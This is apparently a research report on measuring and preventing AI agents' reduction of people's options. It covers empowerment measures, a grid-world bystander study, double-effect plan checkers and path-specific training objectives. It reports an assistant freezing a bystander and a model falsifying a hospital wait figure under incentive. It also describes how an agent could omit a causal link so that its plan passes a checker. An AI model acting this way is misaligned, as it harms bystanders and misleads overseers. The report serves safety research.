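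*Active Inference* (2026) also distinguishes objective empowerment, the control a person could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control they believe they have. In the office where the calendar only looks full, the colleagues could book any of eight slots but believe they can book only two. Their objective empowerment is still 3 bits, but their subjective empowerment has fallen to 1 bit, a loss that an investigator would miss by looking only at the rooms.

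A more basic objection is that empowerment does not depend on what anyone might want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with four possible goals, seven switches and three time steps. A robot can either let the person flip the switches but block every goal, or lock the switches and let the person reach any goal. Potential empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and about 3.7 bits in the second, so an assistant that maximised it would leave the person able to flip switches but unable to reach any goal.

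In their other example, a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers the result the person wants 90 per cent of the time. If someone rewires the interface so that each request produces the other result, the person never succeeds, but the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Call this C(g). Their measure of *individual power* is

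*I = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ*

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable options over unreliable ones. A person who can surely attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. If each slot is a separate goal, the colleagues go from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, a loss of 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2 because this makes the scores symmetric. Someone who can choose among k outcomes then scores log₂ k, and someone who gets one of k outcomes at random whatever they do scores −log₂ k. With this setting, if the booking system honoured each request only half the time, the colleagues' eight slots would be worth log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit, the same as two reliable slots. An agent can therefore reduce people's options by making them all unreliable, even if it removes none.

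Individual power seems to be the better measure for the office, because it counts the things people might want to do. The choice affects how states are ranked. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the states in 1,000 random environments by potential empowerment and by a score that rises with individual power. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order, even though conditions were favourable in that every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had rewired anything.

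However, individual power depends on the list of goals. Suppose four of the slots are in the morning and four in the afternoon, and the colleagues care only about which half of the day they get. They start with two goals, or 1 bit. They lose nothing if the agent leaves one slot in each half, but they lose the whole bit if it leaves only two afternoon slots. Heitzig and Potham accept that a list can distort the result, for instance by dividing some goals more finely than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. One of their remedies is to treat every possible state as a goal.

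The measure also depends on how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham allow for mistakes and calculate that the best number of options to offer someone is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is higher for people who choose more accurately. A colleague with β = 1 picks the slot she wants 73 per cent of the time when there are two slots and 28 per cent when there are eight. With ζ = 2, cutting her slots from eight to two raises her individual power by about 0.8 bits. At β = 2, the same cut lowers it by about 0.4 bits.

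Too many choices can be a burden, but Agent A's owner could use this as an excuse for removing options. It seems safer to calculate a loss as if people chose without error, and to require separate evidence from anyone who says they were overwhelmed.

Each of these measures gives the same figure for both agents, because the bookings leave their colleagues with the same options. The size of the loss, whether 2 bits or 20, is therefore no evidence of intent.

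### What to compare the loss with

The loss is 2 bits if the colleagues would have had all eight slots without the bookings. Other baselines give different losses, although the colleagues end up with two slots in every row below.

| Baseline | Slots under the baseline | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent books nothing | 8 | 2 bits |
| The agent books nothing on a day when a burst pipe closes the same six rooms | 2 | 0 bits |
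| The situation that morning, before the pipe burst | 8 | 2 bits |
| The agent reserves six slots or none, with equal probability | 8 or 2 | 1 bit on average |
| The manager has no agent and reserves six slots personally | 2 | 0 bits |

Comparing the outcome with inaction is the more natural way to judge what an agent did, because comparing it with the morning's situation would mean blaming the agent for the plumbing. The last row instead shows whether giving the manager an agent made things worse for the colleagues. This is useful to someone deciding whether to allow such agents, but it does not count any loss that people were already causing one another.

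Heitzig and Potham mention two rules that could limit an AI system. The system would have to keep people's long-term power either from ever falling below its starting level or from decreasing at any point. They warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. On the day of the burst pipe, an agent under either rule would have to find the colleagues more rooms.

Baselines are harder to choose when people change. Oberman describes someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. Oberman compares a person's position with what they could have attained at the start, without the AI. That baseline stays fixed while the person's unaided ability fades, which Oberman lists as a limitation. But updating the baseline to match the person's present ability would be worse in one respect, because the lost skill would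 no longer count as a loss.

Oberman also defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the AI does, so the loss begins when somebody gives the agent permission, before it acts. If an agent always books first and may take any six slots it likes, no colleague can be sure of getting a particular slot, even in a week when the agent books nothing. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person never exercises it. The definition is good for assessing permissions before deployment but less useful for judging a particular plan, because a considerate agent and a ruthless one with the same permissions get the same score.

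### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of real-world figures on "disempowerment", based on 1.5 million conversations that people had with the Claude chatbot over one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities", so a person can be situationally disempowered without losing any options. In one of the paper's examples, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time has an AI write a public comment that fails to express that view, though they could still have written their own.

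Agent B's colleagues, by contrast, know which two slots are left and pick the one that suits them best. They are therefore not situationally disempowered, but they have lost most of their options.

Since a transcript rarely shows a person's values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, using language models to rate each conversation. In a validation set, over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

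- Severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs was the most common severe kind, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. The rates for value judgements and for actions were lower, but both were above 0.01 per cent.
- There were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.
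- Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health or society, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because users who regret taking advice often don't come back to report it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Changes in the mix of topics do not explain all of the increase, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

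Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This bears on whether such a loss is a means, because if developers train a model on these ratings, and flattering someone's false belief earns a better rating, then the distortion helps the model score well. The correlation alone doesn't establish that. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a standard preference model, the kind of model that scores replies during training. Selecting harder for a high score didn't make disempowering replies much more or much less common, so the distortion didn't help on those prompts.

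They leave two questions for future work, which are how AI narrows the range of actions open to people and how one person's use of AI disempowers others. The bystander study addresses both questions in a much smaller world.

### The bystander experiment

Yang and colleagues' grid world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, score a point on arriving, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Neither learns to work around the assistant. The researchers trained the assistant by trial and error to serve the user in one of two ways. Under *empowerment maximisation*, its reward was the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and it had no information about the user's goal. Under *goal inference*, it was rewarded for helping the user reach the goal it inferred.

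They define *bystander disempowerment* as a difference between two totals:

*D = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant*

Each total adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting less. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The reference assistant in the experiments chose its actions at random.

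Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They call an assistant's action a *tradeoff action* if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does and the bystander loses more from the extra ones than it gains elsewhere. This is little more than the statement that losses that outweigh gains produce a net loss. The theorem does not require the bystander's loss to cause the user's gain. If we count each manager's success as a gain in empowerment, reserving six slots is a tradeoff action for both Agent A and Agent B.

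The main experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each level of capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
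| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a statistically significant difference only in the last two rows. These rows support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment depends on what the assistant learns to do and not just on the layout. Disempowerment also did not increase steadily with capability. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

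In these percentages, any D above zero counts as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that was no better or worse for the bystander than a random one might therefore score around 50 per cent. Five of the eight figures lie between 43 and 61 per cent, and only the 96 per cent figure is clearly far above 50.

The random baseline also changes from row to row. In the last row, a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander, so a trained assistant that never used the power would look good by comparison. This may partly explain why the empowerment-maximising assistant has its lowest rate there. A do-nothing assistant would have been a steadier baseline.

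The empowerment estimate has a further limitation. From each state, the algorithm simulates three steps in which the user and the assistant move at random. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has put the boxes and itself, but not how the assistant would respond if the bystander moved. If the assistant would freeze the bystander as soon as the bystander approached the user, the estimate would treat the bystander as free until that happened.

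As a preliminary remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The same objective did so far less often in the main experiment, so these rates are unlikely to hold for shared spaces in general. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached its own significantly less often.

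Yang and colleagues give the two people equal weight and acknowledge that nothing in the problem determines the right weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each one can do, which may be unrealistic. In an office, an equivalent objective would discourage both Agent A's and Agent B's bookings.

### Did the loss help the assistant?

Yang and colleagues watched recordings from the layouts with the most disempowerment and found a different mechanism at each level of capability. They don't classify these mechanisms as means or side effects. The classification below is this report's interpretation of their descriptions, and each row includes a run that could overturn it. Where the assistant did something, the run applies the fixed-outcome criterion by imposing the bystander's loss in some other way and then retraining the assistant. A small penalty for every action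 would ensure that an assistant with no reason to act stays still.

| What the assistant did | Probable role of the loss | Run that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stood on the bystander's goal | Side effect | Close that square to the bystander from the start. If the assistant no longer stands there, the loss was a means. |
| Built a narrow passage and stood in it | Side effect, with less confidence | Confine the bystander to the same area with a barrier that stops nobody else. If the assistant no longer builds the passage, the loss was a means. |
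| Left the bystander trapped in a corner | Side effect | Remove the trapping box at the start. If the assistant puts it back, it has a use for the bystander's confinement. |
| Froze the bystander | Means | Hold the bystander still whenever the user is near. If the assistant no longer freezes it, the loss was a means. |

The assistant that stood on the bystander's goal could push boxes but not pull them back. It pushed some toward the goal, then stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get in. The assistant did not know where the bystander's goal was, so it was probably not guarding the square. It could still have gained something from keeping the bystander in one place, away from the user, without knowing why the bystander stayed.

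The narrow passage is harder to classify. The assistant formed it by moving boxes from the sides of the grid, and left it only when the user headed that way. Its timing depended on the user's movements, not the bystander's, as one would expect if the bystander's loss was a side effect. But opening the passage only for the user would also keep the bystander out of the user's way. The behaviour varied widely between training runs, so the test would need many repetitions.

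The trapped bystander's loss depends on the baseline. An assistant that did nothing would have produced the same result, so the loss exists only in comparison with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by luck. The loss seems useless to the assistant, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. However, the goal-inference assistant left this bystander worse off than the empowerment-maximising one did, and if it treats a moving bystander as interference, it may do better with the bystander shut away.

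Freezing is the best candidate for a reduction used as a means, if the goal-inference assistant did it to remove interference, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Results from the empowerment-maximising assistant provide some support. Its reward was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, which Yang and colleagues think gave it less incentive to freeze anyone, and its rate on the same layouts was 27 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the goal-inference assistant.

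The researchers call the harm unintentional, but that doesn't settle whether the loss was a means for the assistant. As with other model-free agents, answering that requires looking at the training environment, and here the researchers have a complete record of it. The missing run would also be quick, since by their account training one assistant on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card.

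## Checking a plan against the conditions of double effect

Retraining an assistant to find out what a person's loss of options did for it takes little compute on a five-by-five grid, but a building manager protecting real colleagues would rather examine a booking agent's plan before it runs. A few programs do this by checking plans against the doctrine of double effect. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* and found three applied frameworks for the doctrine, compared with seven for utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce.

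A program that checks a plan against the conditions of double effect needs as input the available actions, their effects, how good or bad each effect is, and which effects the agent is aiming at. Programs differ in how they test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, and the difference can change the verdict on Agent B.

### From conditions to formulas

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built their checker around a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from a list of statements. The list, called Γ, covers how the world works, what the agent must or must not do, and what it intends. An action's effects are the facts it starts or ends, and a function μ assigns each fact a value at each moment. A bad effect can therefore be the end of a good fact, such as the colleagues' loss when the booking ends the fact that six slots are open to them.

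An action at time t passes if it meets four requirements:

1. Γ does not forbid the action.
2. The value of the facts it starts, minus the value of the facts it ends, comes to more than a positive threshold γ when added up from t + 1 to a horizon H.
3. Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and does not prove that it intends any bad one.
4. Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

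If Γ contains nothing about whether Agent A intends its colleagues' loss, the prover cannot show that it does, so Agent A meets the requirement on intention. Missing information therefore counts in the agent's favour on intention but against it on means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, but omit it from the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what might have been.

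To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, the prover deletes every statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still comes about. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track where a third person is standing. In the other, it can push the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. Once the statements about the third person are deleted, switching still saves the two, but pushing saves nobody. With each death counted as −1 and γ set to 0.5, switching passes, and pushing fails only the requirement on means. The simulations and proofs took about four seconds in total.

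Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this test is "far from perfect", and it is least reliable when the good and bad effects involve the same objects. Suppose Γ describes Agent B's side effect as "the colleagues cannot use rooms 1 to 6". Deleting every statement about those rooms leaves nowhere to hold the interviews, so the prover would count the colleagues' loss as a means. If Γ included only the statement that the colleagues were short of choices, Agent B would pass the test.

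They sketch a different rule for planners, programs that build a sequence of steps with preconditions. A bad effect is a means to a good one if some step requires the bad effect and a later step produces the good one. This rule flags Agent A, which needs its colleagues to be short of slots before it proposes the manager's time and confirms the meeting. But it would also flag Agent B if it sent the colleagues an apology before the interviews, because the apology presupposes the loss. The rule should also require the earlier step to help bring about the good effect.

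The philosopher Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* is more permissive than double effect because it allows an agent to use a harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend the harm. Kamm wanted to permit actions that most people accept but double effect rules out, such as diverting the trolley in the loop case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss. A checker for triple effect would drop the requirement on means and keep the one on intention. A harm can be a means without being intended here only because Γ lists intentions separately. Under the fixed-outcome test, a means normally counts as intended. If Agent A listed its colleagues' agreement as its only intention, a triple-effect checker would approve its plan, so the checker would give people little protection against intended reductions.

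### The smart home that would not evacuate

HERA, a system by Felix Lindner and colleagues, uses causal models instead of a theorem prover. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a problem they found in Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. Juno's models resemble the booking agents' graphs, except that every variable is either true or false. Juno counts one event as a cause of another if setting the first to its opposite by hand, as in Bennett's question, stops the second from happening. This leaves the rooms in place, which avoids the problem with deletion.

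Juno permits an action if the action is not bad in itself, none of its intended consequences is bad, at least one of them is good, no bad consequence causes a good one, and the values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Dennis and Fisher applied these checks to a smart home that can switch on the lights and attempt an evacuation. The model contains the following mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the home switches them on.
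- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

The lights being on has a value of −1, for the electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10. When there is a fire at night, the home should obviously do both things, for a total of 9. Juno ruled this out because the lights being on is a bad consequence that causes a good one. If we set "lights on" to false, people cannot see, so they don't leave and are not safe.

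Dennis and Fisher had not expected this, and they argue that many people asked to approve the model would have missed it too. The simplified model they print has two further problems. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, although its value is negative. It also lists people leaving as the only intended consequence of the evacuation and gives that no value, but omits safety, which is worth 10. As printed, the plan fails three of the five checks.

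The researchers could not agree on a solution at first, but are now inclined to treat electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which puts the −1 on a side branch. If we set "electricity used" to false, people can still see, so the −1 no longer counts as a means. This seems right, since a lamp that used no electricity would have worked just as well.

However, the same edit would excuse Agent A. Its developer could give "colleagues short of slots" a value of zero and assign the negative value to a new variable, "colleagues inconvenienced", that affects no other variable. The cases differ because the home needs the light but not the expense, whereas Agent A needs its colleagues to have few options, which is the loss the check is supposed to detect. Whoever runs the checker should therefore decide in advance which losses count, and assign the negative value of each to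 the variable that represents the loss itself.

The ban on bad means also applies however small the harm is. A harm of 0.001 would have stopped the evacuation just as a harm of 1 did. The secular version of the doctrine requires only a stronger reason for harming as a means, and a checker could reflect this by multiplying any harm that serves as a means. With a multiplier of three, the evacuation would score 7 and go ahead.

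Dennis and Fisher recommend testing the finished system on specific scenarios, for example by verifying that the home always evacuates its occupants in a fire, day or night.

### The booking agents on the same checklist

In the running example, each agent loses 1 for making the bookings. We treat this cost as a separate consequence, because Juno does not allow an action that is bad in itself, and both agents would fail immediately if we attached the cost to the action. Suppose the building manager also assigns a value of −4 to the colleagues being short of slots.

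| Check | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action is not bad in itself | Pass | Pass |
| No intended consequence is bad | Pass if it lists only the agreement | Pass |
| Some intended consequence is good | Pass (agreement, 10) | Pass (interviews, 10) |
| No bad consequence causes a good one | Fail | Pass |
| The total is positive | Pass (10 − 4 − 1 = 5) | Pass (10 − 4 − 1 = 5) |

The causal check separates the two agents without relying on what Agent A says it intends. It also stops Agent C, which wants both the interviews and the agreement. The same six bookings would be acceptable if Agent C wanted only the interviews.

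On the day of the burst pipe, Agent A would fail the check even if it booked nothing. The colleagues are short of slots whatever the agent does, and the shortage makes them accept the manager's time. Dennis and Fisher's formula covers every bad consequence in the model, including those the agent did not cause. Limiting the check to losses that the action causes would fix this.

Juno checks only one action ahead. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how Lindner and colleagues extended permissibility checks to whole plans, and adds a way to identify why a plan was refused, such as its reliance on a lie. A checker needs a long enough horizon to catch Agent C. If Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's horizon ended after the interviews but before the colleagues replied about the meeting, Agent C would be indistinguishable from Agent B.

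### Can a language model apply the conditions itself?

Someone has to write these models by hand, but many agents describe their plans in ordinary prose. Having a language model read the prose and apply the conditions would be easier, but the language model would have to distinguish a means from a side effect.

The most common evidence comes from a pair of trolley cases. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) found that seven of eight models would pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one, but six refused to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Gemini 2.5 Pro would push, and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case. These answers look like double effect reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.1 objected that pushing uses a person as an instrument. But pushing also involves physical force, and some other models objected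 to "direct" killing, which could refer to either the force or the use of a person as an instrument.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten fairly small models, and nine prioritized avoiding direct personal harm over reducing total harm. Agent A uses a booking system without touching anybody, so a model that objected only to direct harm would have no reason to stop it. When given an explicit order of priorities instead, all ten models adjusted their answers, but several did not follow the order consistently.

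*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) provides better evidence because it varies physical force independently of whether the harm is a means or a side effect. With text dilemmas, Llama-3.2-90B's odds of acting were about a third lower when the harm was a means. The effect disappeared when the same dilemmas were presented as images. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect with text and was slightly more willing to act with images. Some models are therefore sensitive to the distinction itself, but not reliably.

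The wording of the question also changes a model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) put the lever and footbridge cases to four older OpenAI models in four wordings, 100 times each. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14 per cent of the time when the question only named the trolley problem, and 100 per cent of the time when it described the case. On the footbridge, the same change raised o3-mini's support for pushing from 2 to 71 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's support rose from 7 to 92 per cent when the question changed from whether the user should push to whether pushing is morally permissible. GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" to a version of the lever question that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". A checker based on such a model would need to ask the question in several ways and consult a person if the answers differ.

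Models can also mistakenly infer intention from harm. People tend to call a side effect intentional if it is bad but not if it is good, a pattern known as the *Knobe effect*. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models show this pattern clearly, while the same models before fine-tuning show little sign of it. A model with this bias might conclude that Agent B intended its colleagues' loss simply because the loss was bad for them.

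Test cases that isolate the distinction are also hard to write. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn causal graphs into stories. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all rated harm used as a means as less permissible and more intended than harm that was a side effect. However, GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish the two when writing the stories, so the researchers had to supervise that step.

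In one story by Fränken and colleagues, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, but the public would lose the option of using it for a while because the work requires closing it. They classify the closure as a means. But in one version the city is going to close the park anyway, and Noor still has the same reason to renovate, because closing the park would not by itself improve the facilities. The closure is therefore only foreseen under the fixed-outcome test. Juno's test would count it as a cause of the improvements, since the work cannot go ahead while the park is open. Juno's test is stricter than the definition of intention used here when a plan requires a loss that does not itself produce the benefit.

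### Acting on the verdict

A model that classifies a loss correctly might still ignore its own judgement when it acts. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested for this with 248 scenarios in which breaking a rule brings some advantage. Each model chose an action as the person in the scenario and, in a separate conversation, judged as an observer which option was right. Every scenario also had a version without the incentive.

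In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for her job depends on getting the figure below 30 minutes. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that she should report the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Reblitz-Richardson selected 136 scenarios in which this model's own choices suggested that it was under pressure. With the incentive, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong in 19 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent without the incentive and 58 per cent when it was instructed to break the rule. The selection favours scenarios where the model misbehaves, so the 19 per cent is not a general rate. The uncertainty in the incentive's effect extends down to zero, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, does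 show an effect.

On a larger set of 586 scenarios, the incentive widened the gap between action and judgement by 1.8 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, which Reblitz-Richardson ran without its usual reasoning. Tulu 3 and Meta's model started from the same weights, so the difference between them came from later training.

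Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 closer to their own judgements. But when obeying a written approval rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward obeying the rule. A booking agent that reasons carefully may therefore protect the colleagues only if its instructions mention them. The scenarios do not compare means with side effects, and all five models are small, so the results provide little evidence about how the strongest current agents would treat that distinction.

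### What the submitted plan leaves out

A checker can examine only the plan it receives. Suppose Agent A submits three steps: reserve six slots, propose the manager's time, and record the reply. Its graph shows the colleagues' shortage of slots as a side branch, with no arrow from the shortage to their agreement. Each step is described truthfully, but the plan passes every check in the table because that arrow is missing.

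Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody can verify a system whose intentions are hidden. They note that asking the system to state its intentions means relying on it to report them honestly. Even an honest report may depend on when someone asks for it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes. Models that reasoned before deciding appealed mostly to duties and rules, while models that explained their decisions afterwards appealed more to outcomes. A checker should not take its causal model from the agent's own explanation.

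The building manager could supply the mechanisms instead. For example, the manager could ask the colleagues whether they would accept the proposed time if all eight slots were open. This would restore the missing arrow, and Agent A would fail the check. But asking only covers mechanisms the manager thinks to ask about. The manager can also limit the agent to the steps in the approved plan. If the building then opened two more slots, Agent A would need approval to take them and would have to explain why it wanted them.

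## Training an agent that gains nothing from the loss

A plan check relies on the agent to submit a complete plan, and someone has to repeat it for every new plan. A developer could instead train the agent so that it gains nothing when other people lose options. Agent A would then have no reason to leave its colleagues short of slots. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out a general way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

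Their method trains the agent on a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that reach the agent's reward without passing through a protected part of the world. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the protected part. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent does not intend to affect that part, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. However, the agent is not trying to leave the protected part unchanged, and it may well change it while pursuing something else.

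### Delicate state

The protected part is called the *delicate state*. It is hard to write a reward for, and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. To reward a recommender system for its effect on beliefs, the designers would have to decide which beliefs people ought to have. Giving the system no reason to influence beliefs is easier.

Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

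- There may be no ethical ranking of the possible states, as with beliefs.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The agent may be able to disable the reward. If the delicate state is the reward mechanism itself, a mechanism that the agent has altered may no longer punish the alteration.
- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading agent to move a market price could amount to market manipulation.
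- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

The colleagues' options in the running example seem to qualify. Free slots are easy to count, but the measures of lost options give each slot a different value. Agent A also shows how easily a deliberate plan can harm the colleagues' options.

### Cutting the paths

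The method divides the world at each time step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the agent may freely influence. Each part can depend on both parts at the previous step and on the agent's action, and the reward can depend on all of these. An action can therefore affect the reward through Z either by changing Z directly or by changing S, which then changes Z one step later.

Farquhar and colleagues remove all arrows into the delicate state Z, both from the agent's actions and from S. They keep the arrows out of Z, so the agent can still observe Z and respond to it. No path now leads from an action through Z to the reward, which means the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

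Deleting an arrow from a graph does not change the world, so the training process has to calculate what the agent would have earned if the arrow were missing. The designer picks a default action, ā, such as booking nothing, and estimates how the delicate state would have developed after it. This is the state's *natural course*, written Z(ā). The rule is then

*score of action a = utility if the agent takes a while Z follows Z(ā)*

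apart from a constant that makes no difference to which action is best. In a task with several steps, the calculation also needs an assumption about the agent's later actions, which comes from the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

In the office, the natural course leaves the colleagues with eight slots. The table gives the scores for booking. Under this rule, all three agents score 0 if they book nothing.

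| Agent | Ordinary score for booking | Score with colleagues' slots held at eight | Best action under the new score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (wants the colleagues to agree) | 9 | −1 | Book nothing |
| B (has interviews to host) | 9 | 9 | Book |
| C (wants both) | 19 | 9 | Book |

For Agents A and B, these are the figures that Bennett's question gave, because it also held the colleagues' slots at eight.

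Agent C still books, and its colleagues still end up with two slots and accept the unpopular time. Its manager benefits from their loss, but the training gives Agent C no credit for that benefit. Agent C therefore no longer intends the loss, and if the building opened two more slots, it would have no reason to take them.

These results depend on having the right graph. One of the earlier drawings of Agent A's plan showed the colleagues agreeing because the rooms were full, not because they lacked slots. If the developer used that drawing and protected only "slots left", Agent A would still expect 9 from booking. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical choice.

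### Estimating the natural course

The natural course is what would have happened if the agent had done something else, so nobody observes it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it.

| Estimate | How it would fill in the colleagues' slots | When it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy baseline | Simulate the week under a trusted policy, such as booking nothing | The designer can simulate the whole system |
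| State baseline | Apply a rule, such as "other staff take one slot a day" | The designer knows how the state usually changes |
| Fixed state | Keep the number that was free when the agent decided | The state changes little by itself |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as shortcuts. Suppose other staff will take six slots later in the week whatever the agent does. A policy baseline includes those bookings, so Agent A expects its colleagues to have two slots and to accept the manager's time without its help. A fixed state keeps them at eight slots, so Agent A expects them to refuse. Neither estimate gives Agent A a reason to book, but its prediction from the fixed state is wrong.

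Whatever the method, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that would restore the incentive. It must also not depend on the policy being trained, or the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply.

Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the exact score, because some parts of S affect the reward both directly and through Z. Suppose Agent B's booking changes the shared calendar. The calendar determines whether the interviews go ahead, and a day later it also affects which slots the colleagues can get. The rule requires the calendar with the booking for the first effect and the calendar without the booking for the second, in the same week. A real week has only one calendar, so an experimenter could compare many weeks with bookings to many without, but would never observe the required combination.

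A simulator can avoid this problem under further assumptions about how chance events in the two versions of the week are related. Outside a simulator, the designer must use an approximation. If it is inaccurate, the agent may choose badly, but the approximation will still remove the incentive as long as the agent's action cannot affect it.

Several older safety methods are versions of the same calculation. In 2016, Taylor proposed that an agent could maximise a quantity while ignoring its influence through a chosen channel, though the proposal mostly covered single decisions. Uesato and colleagues designed *decoupled approval* to stop agents tampering with their rewards. In this method, the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the default action is a fresh sample from the agent's policy.

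Everitt and colleagues proposed training a separate model of the user's tastes, freezing it, and rewarding their post recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains no reward by changing the user's opinions, but is still rewarded for finding posts the user already likes. The frozen model has to predict what the *original* user would click on. If its training data came from people whom earlier posts had already influenced, some of the manipulation would be built into the reward. One solution is to train the model on how many clicks each post gets when offered individually.

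### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their rule with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
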